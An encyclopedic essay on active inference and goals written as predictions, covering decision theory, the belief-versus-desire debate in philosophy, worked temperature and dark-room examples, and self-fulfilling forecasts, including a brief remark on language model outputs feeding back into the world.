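# Risks of agents whose goals are written as predictions about the world

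## What it means to write a goal as a prediction

Most theories of rational action give an agent a picture of how the world is and a separate ranking of how the agent would like it to be. ("Agent" here means anything that perceives and acts for a purpose, whether an animal, a person or a computer program.) Some theories in neuroscience, philosophy and machine learning drop the separate ranking and treat a goal as an expectation. The agent predicts that it will be warm, or fed, and then acts to make the prediction come true.

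Writing a goal as a prediction is simple because the agent uses the same probabilities for what will happen and for what ought to happen. But predictions also need to be accurate, and the two uses can conflict. The agent may come to believe that things are as it wants them, or stop wanting what the evidence shows it lacks. A related problem arises for systems that only predict, because people act on forecasts, and a forecast can cause what it describes.

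*Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* traces the idea to cybernetics, the theory of self-regulating systems that Norbert Wiener set out in 1948. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) traces it to William James's ideomotor principle of 1890, according to which picturing a movement's effect sets off the movement. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later built the idea into a mathematical theory called active inference. The theory is appealing because it would explain both perception and action with a single quantity, the mismatch between a model and what the senses deliver.

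### Belief and desire in decision theory

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. On the standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses, though some philosophers dispute this. Probabilities represent the beliefs. Utilities, numbers for how good each outcome would be by the agent's own lights, represent the desires. The orthodox rule multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

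EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A rational agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the outcome's utility.

We can find a person's utilities by offering them lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the lottery and the trip to Bangkok seem equally good to them. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The scale is arbitrary, so it could also run from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4.

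Probabilities, unlike utilities, must add up to one and should change with evidence. A cold person who hears that the heater is broken should lower the probability that pressing the switch will warm the room, but has no reason to like the cold any better. Because decision theory keeps probabilities and utilities separate, bad news can change the plan without changing the goal, and a strong wish cannot change the forecast.

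### A goal as an expectation

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, gave an example of a goal written as a prediction in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He imagines believing that in a few seconds he will be holding a cup of tea. His hand is empty, so the prediction doesn't match what he senses. He can remove the mismatch by dropping the belief or by picking up the cup. *Predictions not commands*, a paper on how the brain controls movement, treats these as two halves of one process, in which perception revises the prediction to fit what is sensed and action changes what is sensed until it fits.

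Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel gave an early statement of the programme in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009). They solved a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car must get up a steep hill, without using reward, value or utility. Instead, they specified a probability distribution over the states they wanted the car to occupy. The agent's model then produced predictions, and the agent acted to fulfil them.

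To see what can go wrong, one needs a handful of quantities. The central one is the agent's **world model**, the probability distribution that it uses to say how the world works and what it will observe:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) · P(s)

In this formula, s is a state of the world that the agent cannot see directly, such as the true temperature of a room, and o is an observation, such as a thermometer reading. P(s) is the agent's prior, or what it believed about the state before looking. P(o | s) describes how states give rise to observations. Many authors call such a model a "generative model" because it can be run forwards to generate imaginary data.

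**Surprise** measures how badly an observation fits a model:

surprise = −ln P(o)

An observation to which the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.6. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) stresses that surprise is a technical quantity and not a feeling, because the word has caused so much confusion. In active inference it also has a second, evaluative sense. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes surprise in this literature as meaning both unexpected and undesirable, and gives the example of a person whose body temperature turns out to be 35°C. An observation can be undesirable without being unexpected. A hiker lost in the snow may correctly forecast a body temperature of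 35°C, and under that forecast the reading carries little surprise. It is surprising only under a distribution that describes how a healthy body should be.

**Precision** is the confidence attached to a prediction or a signal, and for a bell curve it is the inverse of the variance:

precision = 1 / σ²

When a prediction and a signal disagree, their relative precision determines which one changes. In an extreme case, Friston and colleagues built an agent whose model predicted that it was moving along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. The environment itself had no such motion, and anything left alone in it came to rest. But they set the precision of the agent's expectations about its own motion very high, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the evidence could hardly change them. The only remaining way to reduce the error was to move, and the agent traced out the attractor.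 It compensated when an outside force pushed it. With action switched off, it only drifted around its resting point.

A **preference distribution** gives high probability to what the agent wants. One way to build it is to start from utilities and turn them into probabilities:

C(o) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to one, so adding the same amount to every utility does not change them. Doubling every utility makes the distribution more sharply peaked, although in ordinary decision theory it would make no difference. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, call a goal "hard" when nearly all the probability is on one state, and "soft" when it is spread over several.

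The last quantity compares two distributions. Let Q(o) be the agent's **forecast distribution**, what its world model alone leads it to expect under some plan. The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** between forecast and preference is:

D(Q ‖ C) = Σ Q(o) · ln [Q(o) / C(o)]

The divergence is zero when the forecast and the preference distribution are identical, and it grows as the forecast puts more weight on outcomes that have little weight in the preference distribution. Torresan and colleagues interpret it as the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. An agent can choose the plan with the smallest divergence.

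This is close to maximising expected utility, but not the same. Suppose an agent's preference distribution gives tea a probability of 3/4 and coffee 1/4. An expected-utility maximiser with utilities taken from those numbers would order tea every time. An agent that minimises the divergence alone would prefer a 3/4 chance of tea and a 1/4 chance of coffee, because that matches the distribution exactly. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) centre their comparison of such theories on whether an agent should match its desired distribution or merely make desired outcomes likely.

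### A room at 21 degrees

Suppose an agent "expects" its room to be at 21 degrees, and its thermometer reads 17. The designer meant the 21 as a goal but entered it as an ordinary prior, a bell curve centred on 21 with a variance of 1. The thermometer is rather poor, and its errors have a variance of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, here comes down to an average of the two numbers weighted by their precisions, which are 1 for the prior and 0.25 for the sensor:

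(1 × 21 + 0.25 × 17) / (1 + 0.25) = 20.2

The agent concludes that the room is at 20.2 degrees. Its calculation is correct, and 20.2 would have been the right answer if the 21 had been real knowledge about the room. But the 21 was a wish, and including it made the agent's belief about the temperature wrong. Anything else the agent works out from that temperature, such as how long the heater must run, will be based on the same mistake.

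Now swap the variances, so that the sensor is good and the prior is weak:

(0.25 × 21 + 1 × 17) / (0.25 + 1) = 17.8

The agent's belief about the room's temperature is now almost correct, so it barely functions as a goal. If the agent acts to make that belief true, it will warm the room by less than one degree.

A strong prior doesn't protect the goal for long either. If the first agent, with the poor thermometer, takes sixteen independent readings of 17 while the room temperature stays the same, its estimate also falls to 17.8. Enough evidence overrides an ordinary prior, as it should for a belief, but a goal has to survive evidence that it hasn't been met. The early literature got round this with what Kulveit calls "fixed priors" (he thinks the term unfortunate). On this account, evolution has fixed the brain's expectation about body temperature so that no number of cold readings can revise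 it, and the mismatch persists until the animal acts to correct it. Fixing the prior preserves the goal, but it also keeps distorting the estimate of the current temperature as long as that estimate uses the same number.

Buckley and colleagues show both effects in a small simulation. Their agent can move along a line with a heat source at one point, and it senses the local temperature and how fast it is changing. Its goal is written into its world model as a false belief that temperatures drift towards the desired one on their own. The researchers first held the agent still. When its confidence in its senses was far higher than its confidence in the model, it inferred the local temperature correctly and effectively ignored the model. When the two confidences were equal, the inferred temperature settled between the desired and the sensed one. They then let the agent with equal confidences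 move. It started at a temperature of 20, with a desired temperature of 4, and moved until its sensors read 4 and its inferred, sensed and desired temperatures all agreed.

So the agent can correct the distortion by acting to make its false belief true. This works if the agent can act and its actions have the intended effect. An agent that is stuck, or whose heater has failed, goes on believing the room is warmer than it is when it most needs an accurate belief.

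The remedy is to put the goal in a separate distribution. The agent's world model starts with a weak prior over the room's temperature, and its preference distribution is centred on 21 with a variance of 1. When the poor thermometer reads 17, the agent's belief is centred on 17, with the thermometer's variance of 4. If the agent leaves the heater off, its forecast stays centred on 17, and the divergence from its preferences is 8.8. If it turns the heater on and expects a rise of four degrees, the divergence is 0.8, which is above zero because the forecast still has a variance of 4 rather than 1. The agent turns on the heater because that plan has the lower divergence, and it can do so without believing that the room is already warm.

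Recent active inference models generally take this approach. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's probabilities for hidden states as its beliefs and its prior preferences over observations as its desires, so the agent can represent being in one condition while wanting another. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether the two are distinct or whether everything in such a mind is the same kind of expectation. The separated design is somewhat awkward for anyone drawn to the original idea, because the preference distribution obeys the laws of probability but the agent no longer uses it to predict anything.

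### Three kinds of system

Goals and predictions meet in three kinds of system, and the danger differs with the place where the goal sits.

Active inference agents have an explicit preference distribution or, in older versions, a fixed prior inside the world model. They rank plans by expected free energy, a score that combines how closely a plan's expected outcomes match the preferences with how much information the plan should yield. The designer usually has to supply the preferences in advance; Torresan and colleagues note that these agents cannot, in general, learn which preferences they should have.

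Models conditioned on success reach their actions by a different route. The designer adds to the probability model a variable that stands for success, assumes that success has occurred, and asks which action probably came before it:

P(a | success) ∝ P(success | a) · P(a)

Suppose the model starts out giving equal probability to pressing the heater switch and to doing nothing, and that comfort follows 90 percent of the time in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Given comfort, the probability that the agent pressed the switch is 0.9, and the agent acts accordingly. It plans by assuming success and inferring which action led to it. Gottwald and Braun show that one version of active inference, published in 2018, is a special case of this method. Assuming success is risky because it may also make the agent's model of the world too optimistic.

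A trained predictor whose outputs affect the world need not contain any goal that a designer wrote down. A language model learns to predict text, and Kulveit compares it during this basic training to an active inference system that receives sensory input but never acts. Once people use the model, its outputs affect the world because readers repost them or follow their advice. In 2024, Kulveit argued that these effects fed back into the model's learning not at all, or only slowly, and asked what would happen as this feedback loop tightened. The same structure appears outside computing wherever a forecaster has an audience. If savers hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money, the forecast may be a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after the world has reacted to it, and the forecaster will look accurate.

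## Whether a belief can do the work of a desire

In the cold room example, the agent worked properly once its goal had its own distribution, separate from its beliefs. This leaves open whether the separation is necessary or only convenient. Philosophers have long argued about a version of this question. Humeans, who follow the philosopher David Hume, hold that beliefs and desires are distinct states and that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire. Anti-Humeans hold that some beliefs can motivate action on their own.

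### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's notes may contain the same words. But if the man buys margarine when his list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the notes.

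Later philosophers called this difference "direction of fit". A belief has a mind-to-world direction: when it doesn't match the world, the belief should change. A desire has a world-to-mind direction: when it doesn't match, the world should change. This gives the Humean an argument:

1. An agent with an unmet goal must represent both how things are and how they are to be.
2. Evidence that the goal is unmet should change the agent's picture of how things are, and should not by itself change the goal.
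3. A single state cannot both give way to a piece of evidence and hold firm against it.
4. So the agent needs at least two states.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the two states might still be of the same kind. An agent could have one prediction that changes with evidence and another that doesn't. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (British Journal for the Philosophy of Science), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out that anti-Humeans can accept both directions of fit, as long as they add that a belief sometimes has the direction usually reserved for desires. The Humean therefore needs a further argument that it is a mistake to treat the state that doesn't change with evidence as a belief.

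### Lewis's argument

The American philosopher David Lewis offered one in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a sequel of 1996. Lewis thought that beliefs put no constraint on desires: "Any values can go with any credences", a credence being a degree of belief. His opponent holds that to desire something just is to believe that it would be good. In numbers, with desires on a scale from 0 to 1, a rational person wants A to exactly the degree that she believes A to be good:

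V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis also assumed that a rational person who learns something revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, that the equation holds both before and after she does so, and that learning A is true does not change how much she wants A. The third assumption is called invariance. It has some support in the decision theory Lewis used, which *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) sets out. In that theory, the value of A is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by how probable each would be given A. Learning A does not change those weights.

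Suppose now that she learns A. By the equation, her desire for A becomes P(A is good | A). By invariance, it is still what it was before, P(A is good). So:

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

In other words, she must treat whether A is true and whether A is good as independent, whatever she learns. Some evidence would break this independence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she will or won't take a certain job, and equally likely that the job is or isn't a good one, with no connection between the two. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A well-informed friend tells her that she won't both take the job and find it good, which rules out one combination and raises the other three to 1/3 each. The probability that the job is good is now 1/3, but given that she takes it, the probability is 0. The equation therefore sets her desire for the job at 1/3 now and at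 0 once she learns that she will take it, but under invariance the two values must be equal. Lewis concluded that the equation is false.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the friend's message is an odd kind of evidence, because it mixes fact and value. They divide every possibility into a factual part and an evaluative part, and consider a person for whom the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the two parts. Purely factual news can't alter this person's evaluative beliefs, so the independence still holds, and so does the equation. If a person thinks that fact and value are connected, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on invariance. For example, someone who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump may hope that athletic merit depends mostly on jumping, then hope the opposite after learning that the sprint will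 go well. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, add that invariance conflicts with the standard formulation of the theory that Lewis assumed, although they also refute some versions of the equation without assuming invariance.

Lewis's result therefore makes it harder to identify desires with beliefs about goodness, but does not rule it out. Active inference faces a simpler difficulty, because it identifies the desire for an outcome with an expectation that the outcome will occur. If that expectation is an ordinary belief, the equation becomes V(A) = P(A). When the agent learns that A is true, its probability for A rises to 1, and so does its desire for A. Bad news lowers both, so a cold person who hears that the heater is broken comes to want warmth less. Bradley and List's construction can't help, since no uncertain proposition is independent of itself.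 Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, in *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018), equate the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability. Their formula avoids the difficulty only if news about what will happen doesn't change that prior.

### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman holds that an intention, the state of being settled on doing something, is a belief. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he means an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, that the person has because he desires that fulfilment, and that represents itself as this kind of expectation. To show why the definition includes the desire, the notes give the example of an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake. We wouldn't say that he intends to stay awake, but it would be much more plausible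 to say so if he had the belief because he wanted to stay awake. On Velleman's account, then, a belief can serve as an intention, but the person must still have that belief because of a desire.

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, thinks that a belief can produce its own truth and still be a belief. Antill thinks the objection that such a state has the wrong direction of fit confuses two kinds of dependence. A belief is correct if the world is as the belief represents it, even if the belief helped to make the world that way. Suppose a tennis player who is only slightly outmatched wins because she was confident of winning. Her belief that she would win was true in the same sense as a spectator's belief that she would win.

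It is harder to say what could justify the belief before she has it. Holton observes in *Free Will XV*, lecture notes on Velleman, that a person in this position can correctly affirm either of two incompatible futures, because whichever one she affirms will come about. She can't choose between them on the evidence. The philosopher Rae Langton objects that such a belief is faith, not knowledge. She compares it to that of William James's climber, who must leap across a chasm without evidence that he can. His desire to succeed leads him to believe he will, and this belief makes him succeed. Langton also doubts whether anyone can form a belief merely out of confidence that it will make itself true.

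Velleman's defenders can answer part of this by pointing out that a person who knows her belief will make itself true has excellent evidence for it as soon as she holds it. But that evidence comes too late to help her decide what to believe. Antill's own proposal is that she should believe whatever would be best if true, which means she again relies on a value judgement to choose.

### Two questions about one future

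In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft from April 2026, Hieronymi compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, but their reasons differ. The first has answered the question whether she will lose by looking at evidence, such as her opponent's strength. The second has answered the question whether to lose by considering the reasons in favor of losing. A person can ask the first question about anyone, but the second only about herself.

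Hieronymi tests the distinction on an extreme case. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but this prediction does not make you walk. To get you to walk intentionally, rather than just moving your legs for you, the scientists must also make you decide to walk. You will make that decision because something seems to you to count in favor of walking, not because of the evidence that you will walk.

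Many philosophers influenced by Kant have inferred that prediction and decision belong to separate "standpoints", and that nobody can sensibly decide about something while regarding it as certain. Hieronymi rejects this with a second story. A woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays the neuroscientists a small fee to ensure that she decides to go at 7:30 every day. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but remains confident that the scientists will have changed her mind by 7:30. At 7:30 she thinks that she might as well go, and goes. She can make this decision without first losing her confidence that she will make it.

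Hieronymi thinks a decision is pointless when it can't affect the outcome, and that how certain the outcome is doesn't matter. If a genetic condition has a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, the patient has nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. The morning walk is certain, but it still depends on a decision.

Using predictions as goals causes trouble when an agent has good evidence that it won't do what it has good reason to do. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, is invited to review a book and has good reason to write the review, but good evidence that he won't. Because he can predict this without aiming at it, he can still decline the invitation or make a bet that forces him to write. But suppose an agent has only one kind of state, which serves as both belief and desire, and acts to fulfil its firmest predictions.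 If it firmly predicts that it won't write the review, it also aims not to write it.

A defender of the single state could answer that a decision is just a prediction with a different origin. Hieronymi's cases don't rule this out, and she agrees that a decision leaves a person with a view of the future. But her point is precisely that the origins differ. Even if both states have the same format, the agent has to consider what would be good about walking separately from the evidence that it will walk.

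### One kind of state in the brain

Predictive processing is a family of theories, including active inference, in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that these theories don't need separate desires. In his account, desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs, some of which are positioned to cause actions, so a single construct serves as both belief and desire. The agent then acts to make these predictions come true, as in Kulveit's example of the cup of tea, and more precise predictions drive the agent more strongly.

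Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that one state can't represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. In predictive models of the brain, the hand moves because the brain predicts that it is already on the mug and gives little weight to signals that it isn't, so the prediction can't also be a belief that responds to evidence. Yet when something disturbs people's arms as they reach for a target, they notice and correct the movement. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire, but think that at least one must.

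They also cite clinical cases. Some people with addictions expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases seem less decisive, because a theorist could say the brain makes one prediction about pleasure and another about behaviour. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that obsessive-compulsive disorder fits a theory without a basic division between belief and desire. Krupnik treats desire as a chain of inferences that runs from a person's general emotional state down to confidence in particular courses of action, and accepts the implication that people in some sense desire the disorders they suffer from.

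Learning raises another problem. Junker and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein about an agent that drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction must resist evidence, or a long afternoon without a drink would count against it. But it must also give way when the agent learns that the water is contaminated. Raising the prediction's precision can't meet both requirements, because it makes the prediction resist all evidence. One could add exceptions to the prediction, but the list would be endless. A defender might say that the prediction that resists evidence should be about being healthy, so that learning of the contamination changes only the agent's beliefs about how to stay healthy. This reply handles the contaminated water, but it doesn't handle a person whose tastes change.

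Dewhurst's *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* gives reasons to doubt that beliefs and desires must both exist in the brain just because people explain one another so well by talking of them. Everyday psychology also includes habits, life stories and social norms. If a colleague walks to the office fridge, I may expect her to take out chocolate because I saw her put it there, because I know she's hungry, or because she does this every day. Talk of what she wants describes broad patterns in behaviour and was never meant to describe parts of her brain. Dewhurst thinks scientists should revise their use of "belief" and "desire" while everyone else carries on as before. If that is right, the success of the everyday terms is poor evidence about whether the brain contains both beliefs and desires.

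Junker and colleagues think that the two sides have often been discussing different theories. Klein's argument works against what they call optimistic predictive processing, which relies on fixed priors and has no separate desires. In preference predictive processing, which they date to 2015, the agent has a separate preference distribution. They imagine such an agent that prefers seeing red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It explores and learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. Its preferences guide its actions and do not change when its beliefs do, so they meet the Humean criteria for a desire.

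Storing beliefs and desires separately in the agent's memory isn't enough if both change in response to the same evidence. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and others in which an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it meets most often. In simulations where it met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor to an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that spaghetti must be the favourite, and then eats it every night. Such a visitor will always like and expect the same thing. To count as having desires, an agent must learn what is good in a different way from how it learns what is common.

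Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion from within the active inference programme. They separate models of movement, which need no desires, from models of decision-making, which include terms for what the agent desires and how strongly. Their simulated agents leave a dark room for different reasons, and each agent can be described well in ordinary terms of what it wants. On this account, everything in the equations is labelled a belief, but some of those beliefs are desires. This is a reasonable way to resolve the dispute, but it means no longer trying to explain the mind with a single kind of state.

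### What behaviour cannot show

An observer who sees only what an agent does has a further problem, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and preference. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 0.8 chance that her heater will work, and that warmth is worth 10 to her on some scale of effort. She will put up with anything less than 8 units of effort to reach the switch. Later she refuses to make an effort of more than 4. Either of two changes would explain it:

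belief changed: 0.4 × 10 = 4
preference changed: 0.8 × 5 = 4

She may have come to doubt the heater, or she may care less about being warm. More observations can help if the observer already knows something about her beliefs. Experimenters can use lotteries to measure a person's utilities because they state the odds and the person accepts them. But in the decision theory that Lewis used, even a complete list of someone's preferences doesn't determine their probabilities and values, because, as Hájek and Pettit note, many different pairs of these represent the same agent equally well.

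Active inference models have the same problem. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) specify an agent by a prediction model and a preference model. They state that any reinforcement learning agent (one that learns from rewards) that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some such pair. They present this as a strength because it lets researchers compare very different agents in one language. But it also means that a model can match an agent's behaviour well without showing that the agent contains these two parts, or what is in them. A designer who adjusts an agent and sees it try harder can't tell from that alone whether it now cares more about the goal or has become too confident of reaching it.

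## The dark room objection

A theory that replaces desires with predictions has to explain why an agent would ever do anything interesting. If all an agent does is minimise surprise, it seems that it should find a place where nothing happens and stay there. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel heard this so often that they mentioned it in their 2009 paper. In a passage that *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes, they write that friends and colleagues invariably reply that they should then just close their eyes or head for a dark room. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the argument, according to a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. In steps, it runs:

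1. The agent chooses its actions only to minimise surprise.
2. In a dark, silent room every observation is the same, so nothing there is surprising.
3. No other place can do better than that.
4. So the agent should go to such a room and never leave.

Animals and people don't behave like this, so critics conclude that something besides surprise must drive them.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, so getting hungry doesn't by itself explain why the agent would leave. They quote Colin Klein's remark that someone lying there with eyes shut could predict that they would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. Everyone agrees that a real person would get up and eat, but it is hard to explain why minimising surprise would make them do it.

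### Two rooms

With logarithms to base 2, surprise comes out in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries exactly 1 bit. Imagine an agent that can sit in a dark room, where it only ever observes darkness, or in a café, where it observes one of four equally likely things: music, talk, laughter or a dropped plate. If the agent knows these odds, its average surprise in each place is:

dark room: 1 × −log₂ 1 = 0 bits

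café: 4 × ¼ × −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits

The agent chooses the dark room. Now suppose that it has a single fixed model of what it will observe, wherever it happens to be. The model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among the four café outcomes, so that each gets 0.2475:

darkness: −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits

each café outcome: −log₂ 0.2475 = 2.0 bits

The room is as monotonous as before, but every moment in it now costs 6.6 bits, so the agent leaves for the café.

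The result changes again if the model learns. Suppose the model is based on 100 past observations, 1 of darkness and 99 spread evenly over the café outcomes, and the agent adds each new observation to these. Then the door jams, so the agent has to sit in the dark.

| Dark observations since the door jammed | Probability of darkness | Surprise of darkness (bits) | Surprise of each café outcome (bits) |
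|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 5.3 |

After 24 dark observations, the agent finds darkness very slightly less surprising than anything in the café. If someone frees the door at that point, the agent has no reason to go out, and the longer it stays, the more surprising the café becomes. More experience beforehand only delays this, so an agent with 10,000 past observations in the same proportions would reach the same point after about 2,400 dark ones.

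### Surprising to whom?

The best-known reply relies on the fixed model. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents it as a conversation in which Friston speaks as a physicist, Thornton as an information theorist and Clark as a philosopher. Friston says the objection confuses how varied a creature's sensations are with how surprising they are under its own model. A creature that evolved among changing sights and sounds expects change, so it finds a dark room surprising and leaves as soon as it can. Animals that evolved to live in caves can stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) calls the dark room problem a misapprehension for the same reason.

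Thornton worries that this makes the theory too easy to satisfy. He imagines four robots at a football match, all built to minimise surprise, whose cameras pick up a blob of pink pixels. The first robot models how light falls on solid objects. Pink is fairly unlikely under that model, so the robot tries to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second models the statistics of the image, in which blobs are normal, and does nothing. The third has a model that predicts neighbouring pixels will differ, so it wanders about the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four are reducing surprise, so we can't predict what a robot will do from the principle alone.

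Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model has the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark asks what counts as the environment and over what period to take the average, since many species share a wood and it's unclear what would make one of them the optimal inhabitant. Friston also accepts that his argument contains a tautology, and says it is deliberate. Creatures that live in dark rooms exist only if they can survive, much as fit animals are the ones that are still around.

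This reply defeats the argument as stated, because an unchanging environment is unsurprising only to an agent that expects one. The appeal to evolution is less satisfying. If people expect light and company because ancestors with other expectations died out, then selection for survival and reproduction explains the expectation, and minimising surprise explains only how the expectation leads to action.

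Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, thinks that the dark room objection combines three different problems. The "negative problem" is that minimising surprise seems to require avoiding all stimulation, and Friston's reply deals with that. The "positive problem" is that an agent which seeks what it expects still seems unlikely to play, explore or take opportunities. Sims borrows two examples from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a woman who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unusual for her, and whether a wolf that finds plenty of deer should eat only its usual amount. One can answer that the woman has a deeper expectation of being fed, which outweighs her expectation of being poor. But this leads to the third problem, the "triviality problem", because a theorist who can add deeper expectations whenever they are needed can explain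 any behaviour.

Sims doesn't regard triviality as a fatal objection, since natural selection can also look true by definition and almost nobody denies that it is empirical. But the comparison is limited, because a biologist can measure a finch's beak without first counting its offspring, whereas theorists have mostly inferred these deep expectations from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A "mixed" theory would avoid all three problems by adding processes that seek reward without predicting anything, but it would give up the single principle that made the idea attractive.

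### Optimistic predictions

The jammed door shows that a creature's expectations must also persist when experience contradicts them. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) address this in *Controlled Optimism*, a reply to Sun and Firestone. They say that an animal keeps foraging through a famine because some predictions about its body are innate and very precise, like the fixed prior for body temperature. Other predictions gain precision from habit, or from parents and peers. A hunger striker has temporarily given more precision to a political expectation than to signals from the stomach. Precision can also fall. A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz, and then finds that she isn't very good at maths, revises the expectation, so it stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief.

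In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by adding a thermostat, a drip with the right electrolytes, and provisions for every other bodily function to the room. All the innate predictions about the body now come true, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay. The optimist can reply that people also expect friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone ask what makes these expectations optimistic. An ascetic's optimistic forecast might be a day of solitary meditation, which counts as optimistic because the ascetic wants it. If so, we need to know what people want before we can use the theory to say which predictions will motivate them.

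They also describe pessimistic predictions, which raise the same problem as the Professor Procrastinate case. Someone who predicts that she will drink too much on an evening out takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. Her friends now expect her to drink too much as well, so if people acted to fulfil their predictions, her friends would encourage her to drink.

Van de Cruys and colleagues could answer that precise predictions about the position and movement of one's own body are what set off action, and a gloomy thought about the evening need not be one of those. This seems right but incomplete. The brain must then treat the prediction of lifting a glass differently from the prediction of being drunk by midnight, and this difference must follow what the person wants, so it has the same role that desire has in other theories.

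### Curiosity and speed

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory without relying on optimism. An agent that wants little surprise over a long future should learn how its world works, even if learning means more surprise now. The expected free energy of a plan therefore includes a term for how much the agent expects to learn from it, and the agent would learn nothing by staying in the dark room. Seth and colleagues stress that this term follows from the mathematics and was not added to avoid the objection.

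In the two-room world, curiosity draws the agent out of the dark room only temporarily. At first the agent doesn't know how often plates drop in the café, so its visits are informative. After a few thousand observations, it knows that the four outcomes are equally likely. It still can't predict the next sound, but it learns almost nothing from hearing it. If it has no preferences, it again compares 0 bits of uncertainty in the dark room with 2 bits in the café, and returns to the dark room. A real environment is much larger and keeps changing, so an animal may never run out of things to learn. Whether it stays out of the dark room then depends on its surroundings and on how far ahead it looks.

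Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify how far ahead they mean, whether a day, a lifetime or longer. They also think much of what people do has little to do with learning. People replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may finally take the trip she has always wanted, though she has little time left to use better predictions. Seth and colleagues partly concede this, answering "In the details, perhaps not" to the question of whether their approach will explain riding rollercoasters and reading poetry.

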